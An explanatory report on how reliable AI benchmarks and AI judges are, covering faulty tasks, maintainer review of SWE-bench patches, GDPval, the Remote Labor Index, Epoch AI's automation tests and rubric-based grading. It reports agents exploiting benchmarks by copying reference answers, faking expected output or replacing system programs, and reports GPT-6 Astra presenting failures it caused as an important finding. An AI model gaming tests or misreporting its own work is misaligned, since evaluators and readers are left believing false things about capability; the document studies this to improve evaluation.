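A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, which helps explain why the errors lasted so long. OpenAI also reports that better models have made faults in benchmarks easier to find. Evaluators are thus slow to detect bad tests as well as new abilities, and models lose points for correct answers until someone fixes the errors in the answer key.

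Epoch AI now also audits other organisations' benchmarks. Stewart (2026) announced the programme, Benchmark Reviews, in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Two weeks later, in the same publication, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported one new verdict of "Verified" and three of "Flawed", and said four more benchmarks had too little information for a verdict. SWE-bench Verified is among the benchmarks labelled "Flawed".

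Inspecting tasks does not catch errors that come from how evaluators run them. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold, the software that supplies a model's prompts and tools, shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Many faults start with how people write tasks. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes six kinds of bad task, based on more than a year of work on Terminal-Bench. Bercovich did not measure how these tasks affect scores, but it is usually clear whether they would likely raise or lower them.

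| Fault | Example | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated instructions | A long, repetitive brief that helps the agent succeed | Too high |
| Over-prescriptive instructions | The author lists the steps instead of stating the goal | Too high, if the test is meant to measure problem-solving |
| Clerical difficulty | An answer fails because of a dollar sign before a number | Too low |
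| Hidden knowledge | The official solution uses facts that the agent had no way to discover | Too low |
| Tests of the wrong thing | A test checks for a software library that the task never required | Too low |
| Reward hacking and leaks | The agent can find the reference answer and copy it | Too high |

Three of the six make models look worse than they are. Bercovich advises reading the records of failed attempts and asking whether the agent failed because the task was hard or because it was unfair.

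Even a careful author can struggle to set a fair pass mark. Bercovich ran one solution 25 times on a task that involved training a model of word meanings. The model was supposed to complete the analogy "queen − woman + man" with "king", but the rank of "king" among its suggestions varied from 1 to 40 across the runs. A test that required "king" to be in the top ten would have failed some runs of a working solution.

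Cheating inflates scores. Bercovich cites an audit of five public benchmarks like Terminal-Bench, in which more than 15% of the tasks were open to reward hacking, though an ordinary agent may cheat on far fewer. Exploits ranged from faking the expected output to replacing system programs.

### Tasks with no single correct result

A benchmark author can fix a bad function name or a wrong answer key. Zhou and Shbita studied two kinds of task where the problem is more fundamental because many different results could be acceptable.

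The first is complex instruction following, in which a model has to satisfy several connected requirements. Zhou and Shbita's meaningless string scored almost as well as GPT-2 on the IFEval benchmark, which is also sensitive to wording. They cite research in which reordering or rephrasing its instructions cut scores by up to 61.8%. A model that truly followed instructions should not be affected that much. They also note that training on a public dataset with the same structure as IFEval can raise scores without leaking any test questions.

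Other benchmarks in this area have more natural tasks but less stable scores. On ComplexBench, switching between the English and Chinese versions changes scores by 2–4%. FollowBench adds requirements one at a time, and nearly all models do worse as the number grows. It is hard to tell from the score which requirement a model missed, or whether it misunderstood the instruction or wrote poor content.

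The second task is turning a written description into a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which people or programs exchange messages. One description can have several correct diagrams. Two AI judges scored each diagram on separate criteria, including syntax, logic and completeness. When Zhou and Shbita added worked examples to the prompt, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's logic score rose from 67.71 to 80.58, and Granite 3.3-8B-Instruct's rose from 58.90 to 73.90. But the combined score, which weighted all criteria equally, went down.

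Someone who saw only the combined score would have dropped the worked examples, even if logic mattered most to the people using the diagrams. The fall in that score suggests that the examples improved logic but made something else worse, perhaps completeness. Both judges were AI models, so the gain in logic is only as certain as their marks. Zhou and Shbita recommend reporting each criterion separately and using software for whatever it can decide. For example, software can check a diagram's syntax, so the AI judges need only assess its meaning.

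### Can a flawed benchmark still rank models correctly?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He also defends what they have achieved. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, not their scores.

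In image recognition, models that did well on ImageNet, the leading benchmark of the 2010s, also tended to do well on other datasets, though their accuracy figures changed. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

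*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels in ten well-known test sets, and 6% of those in ImageNet's, were wrong. Here too, removing or correcting the wrong labels left the relative rankings of models unchanged on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. But those error rates are far below the roughly 30% in SWE-bench Pro.

A faulty task does not affect a ranking if it lowers every model's score equally, but contamination makes the effect unequal. Suppose 82 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are impossible to pass without having seen the answer. Model A solves 85% of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones, and scores 71%. Model B solves only 80% of the sound tasks but has memorised the answers to 31 of the faulty ones, so it scores 73% and ranks first.

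Hardt agrees that rankings of language models are less reliable, partly because evaluators don't know what a model saw in training. A worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. Evaluators would need enough suitable training examples, which are hard to get for fuzzy tasks, and a way to train each model, which is hard to arrange when only its developer can modify it.

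Language-model benchmarks also often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models. AI judges introduce bias by favouring their own output. When the models being tested are at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the rankings of 53 language models agree across 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. The capability rankings often agreed as strongly between benchmarks of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, as between benchmarks of the same ability. This partly supports Hardt, since a model that leads on one capability benchmark will tend to lead on others. But a high rank on a reasoning benchmark may therefore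 not reveal much about reasoning in particular.

Safety rankings were less consistent, and benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a model.

In some cases, benchmarks that shared a scoring format agreed more closely than benchmarks that tested the same ability, so a ranking from multiple-choice questions may not hold for written answers. Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that need human scoring or more than one exchange with the model. Their results therefore don't show whether the models that lead on checkable tasks also lead on long tasks without clear success criteria. Even a correct ranking would not show whether the leading model was good enough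 to do the work.

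## Experts re-marking finished work

Evaluators can find out whether passing answers are good enough to use by asking experts to mark them again. Software suits this method because open-source projects already have maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. A maintainer can therefore review the same code that a benchmark's tests have scored.

METR's *Research Update* describes a small first comparison from August 2025. METR took 18 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from two large open-source projects that had been part of its trial of AI and developer productivity. Each issue had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the issues to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then ran tests that the agent never saw, which the maintainers had written for their own solutions. METR's staff also reviewed a sample of the attempts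 by hand to judge whether the project could merge each one (add it to the main code) without substantial extra work.

The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR excluded attempts in which the agent had found the maintainers' own solution online, and reviewed 15 submissions, none of which was ready to merge.

One issue was a request for a function that extracts part of a text and treats each emoji as a single character, even if the computer stores it as several. The maintainers' 26 tests cover the function's behaviour well. For example, one checks that the second character of a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand is the pizza. But the agent's code contains a check that can never succeed, because it adds one to the length of a list and then compares the result with zero. The check does no harm, and no test of the function's output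 could reveal it, but a maintainer would probably want it removed.

METR looked for five types of problem, including faults like this one.

| Problem | In the 11 submissions that failed the tests | In the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
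| Other faults, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of the five problems. Except for the first, the problems were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed. But only four submissions passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points in that group's rates.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The 26 minutes are about a third of the time the original work took, so such a submission might have saved a maintainer time even if it wasn't mergeable as submitted. METR calls these estimates very rough and did not break them down by type of problem.

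The agent's 38% success rate is roughly what one would expect for issues averaging 1.3 hours, since METR had earlier estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. The rate fell to zero because METR changed the standard. The new standard was demanding, because both projects are large and mature and require thorough tests and documentation. METR's staff, who did not maintain either project, also knew they were reviewing an AI's work.

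### Asking the maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study that dealt with several of these weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the 31 that had failed to look for false fails.

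The maintainers worked on GitHub, the website where they normally review code, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR made the task easier for the models by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

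Maintainers can disagree about what deserves merging, so METR tested how often they would accept good code by mixing in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore reports each model's acceptance rate as a share of this human baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%.

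This adjustment is a special case of the formula for correcting an imperfect grader, p = (q − f) / (t − f), where p is the true rate of good patches, q is the 34% acceptance rate, t is the 68% chance that a maintainer accepts good work, and f, the chance of accepting bad work, is zero. If maintainers accepted 10% of bad patches, the true rate would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%. The 68% baseline is also uncertain, because a sample of 47 patches has a margin of error of about 13 points. Even with f at zero, the adjusted score could be from about 42% to 62%. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

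Across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

These figures count every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable. Among the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, METR found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI found many overly strict tests when it audited the same benchmark, but it looked at problems that a strong model often failed. A sample of 27 issues is too small to rule out a false-fail rate of 10%. But that rate would matter little here, because if a model fails a third of the issues, about 3% of all its patches would be good ones that the tests had rejected.

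Maintainers' fussiness about final details does not fully explain the gap. METR recalculated the results with a lower bar, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this bar, but the models' adjusted scores were still about half of what the tests suggested.

### Why maintainers rejected the patches

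METR sorted the rejections by main reason. Some patches did not fix the issue or contained bugs. Others fixed it but broke code elsewhere in the project. A third group worked but was badly written, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model in ways the test scores don't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. Its successor, Claude Opus 4, was accepted only slightly more often, but many patches shifted from failing the tests to being rejected only for poor code quality, which is much closer to success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on almost as many issues as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (61 against 63), but its code quality was substantially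 worse than the Anthropic models'.

The maintainers accepted far more than METR's staff had in August, when the staff judged none of the 15 submissions mergeable. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The human solutions in the first study changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the second. Only the first study counted missing tests against a submission, and all four submissions that passed had that problem. Most models in the second study were also newer.

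### Is the gap widening?

Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates. METR treats this as weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Among models that were the best available when released, which excludes GPT-5, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

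The gap in percentage points can also widen without models falling behind on code quality. If maintainers always reject half of the patches that pass the tests, a model with a 40% pass rate has a gap of 20 points, and one with an 80% pass rate has a gap of 40. The gap doubles even though a passing patch is just as likely to be acceptable. The share of passing patches that maintainers reject is a better measure of whether tests are becoming a worse guide.

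METR lists other limits. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, because METR had restored old versions of the code. They may have recognised some human patches, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse. The study covered one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models, which would show whether the gap has narrowed.

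### Inability or poor elicitation?

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt at each issue, while a human developer usually revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. The August study also used a basic agent with general instructions, and METR suggests that project-specific instructions with good examples could close part of the gap.

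Many of the faults would be easy to fix one at a time, for example by telling the agent that it forgot the documentation. But a patch needs to have none of these faults. If an agent met each of five requirements 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all five only 33% of the time. If it met each one 95% of the time, it would meet all five 77% of the time. A modest improvement in prompting could therefore greatly increase how many patches maintainers accept.

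Poor elicitation is a less convincing explanation for patches that failed to fix the issue or broke other code, because a reminder about the project's style would not have helped with those. Instructions also stop counting as elicitation once they are detailed enough. As with the Helm documentation, a maintainer who lists everything the patch should contain has done part of the work.

An experiment could separate these explanations by letting agents respond to reviewers' comments and recording how much of the reviewers' time this takes. METR similarly suggests comparing the total time that agents and people need to finish a patch. If agents needed only one short round of comments, the missing requirements would be a minor inconvenience, but if reviewers had to find a new bug in every round, better prompting would be unlikely to solve the problem.

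METR notes that maintainers' standards may also change as AI writes and reviews more code. It suggests that documentation and code quality may matter less for AI agents, which have more memorised knowledge and better short-term memory than people. METR thinks it somewhat unlikely that these standards will stop mattering, because they generally become more useful as a project grows.

### GDPval

Few professions have an equivalent of the maintainer, who decides in public whether to accept a piece of work. In *GDPval*, a benchmark built for OpenAI by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), experts instead compare AI's work with a professional's. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files,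 and the document, spreadsheet, presentation or other product that the professional delivered. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The experts may sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from an AI, since Grok's work, for instance, occasionally included its name.

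Experts can prefer a piece of work for its appearance or its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Someone who needed correct figures and didn't care about layout might therefore have preferred GPT-5, even though Claude won more comparisons overall.

Patwardhan and colleagues also had experts re-mark the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. Most often, the experts rated its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They considered about 29% of the losing deliverables unfit for use, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis. In about 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first expert and preferred GPT-5's version. That much disagreement is normal for this kind of work, since two experts who judged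 the same comparison agreed 71% of the time.

The team used its results to estimate how much time a professional would save by trying the model first. The professional lets the model do the task, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. If M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the time a person needs for the task and w the model's win rate, the expected time is:

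M + R + (1 − w)H

For GPT-5, w was 39% and M was less than five minutes. R averaged 109 minutes and H averaged 404, so the total is about 360 minutes, and the professional works about 1.12 times as fast as without AI. Comparing only the model's time with the person's would give a speed-up of 90 times. Most of that apparent saving disappears because somebody has to check the work and redo whatever isn't good enough. When M is negligible, the model saves time only if w is greater than R / H, which is about 27% here. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, so it would have slowed the professional down.

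This estimate understates the time saved, because a professional would often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again. But it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes the reviewer misses, which in some occupations could outweigh the time saved.

GDPval also offers some direct evidence on elicitation, because its first scores understated what GPT-5 could do. GPT-5 often lost because of obvious formatting errors, so the team wrote a general prompt that required it to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. But 64% of its PowerPoint files still had egregious formatting errors, down from 86%.

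The tasks favour the models because each request contains the full context, whereas an employee often has to work out what a manager wants and where to find the data. In a separate experiment, the team cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to look in the reference files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. In a February 2026 Epoch AI report, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham expect progress on benchmarks of economically valuable work in general to track economic usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation.

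Because expert comparisons are slow and expensive, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a version called GDPval-AA in which an AI judge compares the deliverables. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* with a score of 1667. By June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1890. These scores rate models against one another, so they show rapid progress but don't measure how often a professional would prefer the AI's work. They also depend on the judge. The automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and they do not consider it a full substitute for expert grading. METR suspects that GDPval-AA, like SWE-bench Verified, could mislead anyone who uses its scores to judge how useful a model is in real work.

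### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on whole freelance projects and got a very different result. They collected 240 projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers they hired on Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, video production, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and any accompanying files, and has to produce the finished work.

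Three evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's. They choose one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is better overall than the freelancer's.

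The majority decides, and the second and third verdicts count as success. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded on 2.1%, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. These figures date from October 2025 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried writing a rubric for each project, but gave this up because work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. A logo can have the right colours, size and text and still look amateurish. They used a single overall judgement instead, which let evaluators go straight to the worst fault and took only 11.4 minutes on average.

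Many of the faults were easy to see. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one fault. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next, or a floor plan did not match the client's sketch. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data retrieval.

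The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. High agreement is easy to reach when almost every deliverable fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree about 94% of the time, so the figure is little evidence of whether they could agree on borderline work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents improve, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and allowing more time. They also checked every deliverable that the evaluators had marked as a success, which makes false passes less likely.

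Every agent scored under 3% on the test, too low to show much progress, so evaluators also compared pairs of deliverables and judged which was closer to completing the project. Mazeika and colleagues converted these judgments into Elo ratings, as used in chess, with the freelancers fixed at 1,000. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, which corresponds to odds of about 1.8 to 1 in favour of Manus. Newer models generally did better than older ones, even though they failed nearly every project. Evaluators agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing, and directly contradicted each other in only 5.9% of cases.

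### Preferred or acceptable?

Both benchmarks compare AI with professionals and came out in the same month, yet the best scores were 47.6% and 2.5%. Part of the reason is that the first score reflects a relative preference, while the second depends on work meeting a minimum standard.

Suppose a client accepts any work that scores at least 60 points. If a professional always scores 80 and an AI always scores 75, experts will always prefer the professional's work, but the client will accept everything the AI produces. If the professional always scores 50 and the AI 55, experts will always prefer the AI's work, but the client will reject all of it. Human work this weak is plausible, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

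GDPval seems closer to the first case. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and experts rated about 29% of the losing work unfit for use. If all the winning work was usable, then at most 18% of all its deliverables were unfit, which leaves at least 82% acceptable. By this rough estimate, scoring work on whether a client would accept it would have doubled GPT-5's score.

The grading rule therefore cannot explain why the Remote Labor Index gives such a low figure. It is also stricter than "acceptable to a client" suggests, because the AI's work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does, which is similar to GDPval's "better than or as good as". The main difference is probably the tasks. GDPval's requests give detailed instructions and typically call for a single file. A freelance project may call for a video, a 3D model or a working game, and one missing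 or corrupted part can make the whole delivery useless. Freelance projects also take longer, and even within GDPval, models' win rates fall steadily as tasks take more time.

The two benchmarks also differed in what evaluators knew. In GDPval, they did not know which work was the professional's, while in the Remote Labor Index they used the freelancer's work as the reference. This could make them quicker to notice where the AI's version departed from it, even if a client would have been happy with either. Measuring how much each difference matters would require evaluators to mark the same deliverables under both benchmarks' rules.

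### Can AI automate Epoch?

Epoch AI has run a smaller test with much newer models and its own staff's work. The idea comes from its *How close is AI to taking my job*, which proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and periodically checking how well AI can do them. The researcher Anson Ho tried this in February 2026, and AI failed all the tasks.

In October 2026, Epoch AI extended the test to six models and 11 tasks. According to Mantell and Stewart, the tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. This setup tests whether a model can find out for itself what the organisation wants, which GDPval mostly leaves out.

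*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would use to judge an employee's work. Epoch AI could safely hand over a task only if a model scored 100%, so a model that met 65% of the criteria on every task would complete none of the tasks. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the models' work if a person had submitted it.

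| Test | Rule for success | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's maintainer review | A maintainer would merge the patch, relative to human patches | On average 24.2 points below the test scores | March 2026 |
| GDPval | Experts rate the work better than or as good as a professional's | 47.6% of comparisons | October 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | The work satisfies the brief as well as a freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% of projects | October 2025 |
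| Epoch AI's own tasks | The work meets every criterion for an employee's work | 65% of criteria, with no model reliably meeting the standard | October 2026 |

The criteria AI meets may be the easy ones, so the 65% does not mean that it is nearly two-thirds of the way to doing these jobs. Models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the report would have believed something false about those models, even if the report met most of the other criteria.

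The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from, but produced a chart so crowded it was hard to read. An Epoch AI designer who did the same task made a simple chart.

The results come from only 11 tasks at a single organisation, so they may not apply to other workplaces. An employee's first attempt might also fail some criteria, and METR's experience with human patches suggests that how often this happens is worth measuring.

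Epoch AI removed one basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. Removing such tasks keeps the test challenging but also holds the average score down. If Epoch AI did this for several years, the score could stay flat while AI took over more of the work, so a count of removed tasks would be a useful second measure.

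The next models did not reach the standard either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real Epoch AI tasks. None did the work as well as Epoch AI expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

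## Rubrics and AI judges under test

Expert marking takes too long to repeat for every new model, so developers of larger tests often have experts write a rubric once and leave the marking to an AI judge. OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems in physics, chemistry and biology. Scientists wrote research problems meant to take at least three to five hours each, along with a ten-point rubric for every problem. Answers earn points for steps in the reasoning as well as the conclusion, and pass with at least seven.

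One problem concerns a polymer designed to conduct electricity. Chemists first build a soluble chain, then use a mild oxidant to turn it into the conducting form. The task is to explain why this route works, how the second stage happens and why the product should conduct. The table below shows an invented answer marked against a shortened version of the real rubric.

| What earns credit | Points | The invented answer | Earned |
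|---|---|---|---|
| Three advantages of the two-stage route | 1 | Gives all three | 1 |
| Why the first stage needs a highly reactive catalyst | 1 | Explains it correctly | 1 |
| How the oxidation starts, proceeds and ends | 3 | Describes the overall reaction but not how it starts | 1 |
| Why the finished chain is flat | 1 | Explains it correctly | 1 |
| Why flat chains conduct well | 1 | Explains it correctly | 1 |
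| Why the polymer accepts electrons easily | 1 | Names the right chemical groups but only one of their two effects | 0.5 |
| What follows from accepting electrons easily | 1 | Gives both consequences | 1 |
| Which conflicting design demands the polymer reconciles | 1 | Says only that the work is important | 0 |

The total is 6.5, so the answer fails. Wang and colleagues told the problem writers to keep human and AI marks within half a point of each other overall. That limit is tight, but an extra half point for the last criterion would turn this fail into a pass.

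The judge, GPT-5, also has instructions to treat the rubric as the gold standard, even if it evaluates the rubric as wrong. This keeps the marking consistent, but the invented answer would still have lost two points if it had proposed a different but equally sound way for the oxidation to start.

GPT-5.2 passed 25% of these research problems, compared with 77% of the short-answer problems in the style of science olympiads. Nobody measured how often scientists would reach seven points, so the 25% has no human baseline like the one METR obtained from merged patches. Wang and colleagues discarded or changed problems that OpenAI's models did well on, which probably makes those models look worse relative to their rivals.

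### How much does the judge matter?

A cheap judge may be good enough if the rubric is good. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then marked every answer three times. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores and differences between judges only 0.2%, so more expensive judges gave almost the same marks. The judges also gave blank answer sheets zero every time and official answers 99% on average, so they weren't just agreeing on arbitrary marks.

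Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported a less encouraging result in *RubricBench*. They asked seven models to pick the better response in each of 1,147 pairs, using no rubric, the model's own rubric, or one written by human experts who hadn't seen the responses. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the models.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
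| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Guessing would score 50%. Some judges scored lower because the team deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the figures don't measure how often judges err on ordinary work. The gap between the last two columns is more informative. It was between 22 and 28 percentage points for all seven models.

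More compute did not close the gap between model-written and human rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.0% with its own rubric but 75.4% with just two criteria from the human rubric.

The models tended to write criteria for the wrong things. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% scored higher than one that asked. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote matched none of the human ones.

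The two studies are compatible because Lin's judges usually had an official answer. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept any official answer, and the judges' reliability hardly changed, going from 0.880 to 0.888 on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. When Lin removed the official answers too, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4 percentage points. Marks held up on a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could work out for themselves, but not on questions where they needed the official answer.

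RubricBench also supports Lin's view of judges. With human rubrics, every model except GPT-4o-mini scored between 82% and 86%, although the models differed widely without them. The choice of judge matters much less once someone has decided what a good answer contains. Some of the remaining errors came from judges ignoring the rubric. In one case, a judge noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required but still preferred it for its better explanation.

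Fuzzy tasks often have no official answer, so their evaluators are closer to the position of the RubricBench models. On Lin's essay questions, for example, the judges scored the six configurations' essays within four percentage points of one another, even with a 26-level scale. No human marked the essays, so it's unclear whether they were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

Models write better rubrics when they have relevant material. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found that a small model's rubrics for medical questions were unlike those physicians wrote, and that showing it physicians' rubrics for similar questions helped. The models that drafted DoGBench's rubrics could study each software project, which may be why those rubrics covered most of what maintainers wanted. A model writing a rubric for a new research question has less to consult. The newest models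 in RubricBench date from early 2026, and later ones may have narrowed the gap.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

An obvious remedy for an unreliable judge is to use several and take the majority verdict. If three judges each misjudge 20% of answers, independently of one another, at least two will misjudge the same answer about 10% of the time. The panel's error rate is therefore about half that of a single judge.

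Now suppose that 15% of the answers fool all three judges and that only their other mistakes are independent. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is wrong on nearly 16% of answers. Adding more judges with the same blind spot cannot bring the majority's error rate below 15%.

Real judges seem closer to the second case. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They expected such different designs to fail on different items. But on the 84 items where a decision model called Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with about 50.3% if the errors were independent. For another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and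 47.9%.

As a result, no panel that took its judges' median verdict was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. More expensive language models also made most of the same errors.

Some of these "errors" may be sound verdicts. Several people had marked 72 of Jev's 84 items, and they disagreed on 62 of those. The human raters may also have followed conventions missing from the criteria given to the judges. If so, the remedy is to add those conventions to the criteria, since another judge given the same criteria would probably make the same mistake.

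Shared errors also undermine the common practice of saving experts' time by sending them only the answers on which AI judges disagree. When every judge makes the same error, their agreement makes the answer look like an easy case, so no expert reviews it.

### Length, style and family loyalty

Researchers can measure a judge's bias by changing something that shouldn't matter and counting how many verdicts change. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) applies this test to two language models from 2024, five from 2026 and eight decision models. Swapping the order of two answers changed 37% of verdicts for one 2024 model and 21% for the other, beyond the changes that came from asking again. For the 2026 language models, it changed at most 6%.

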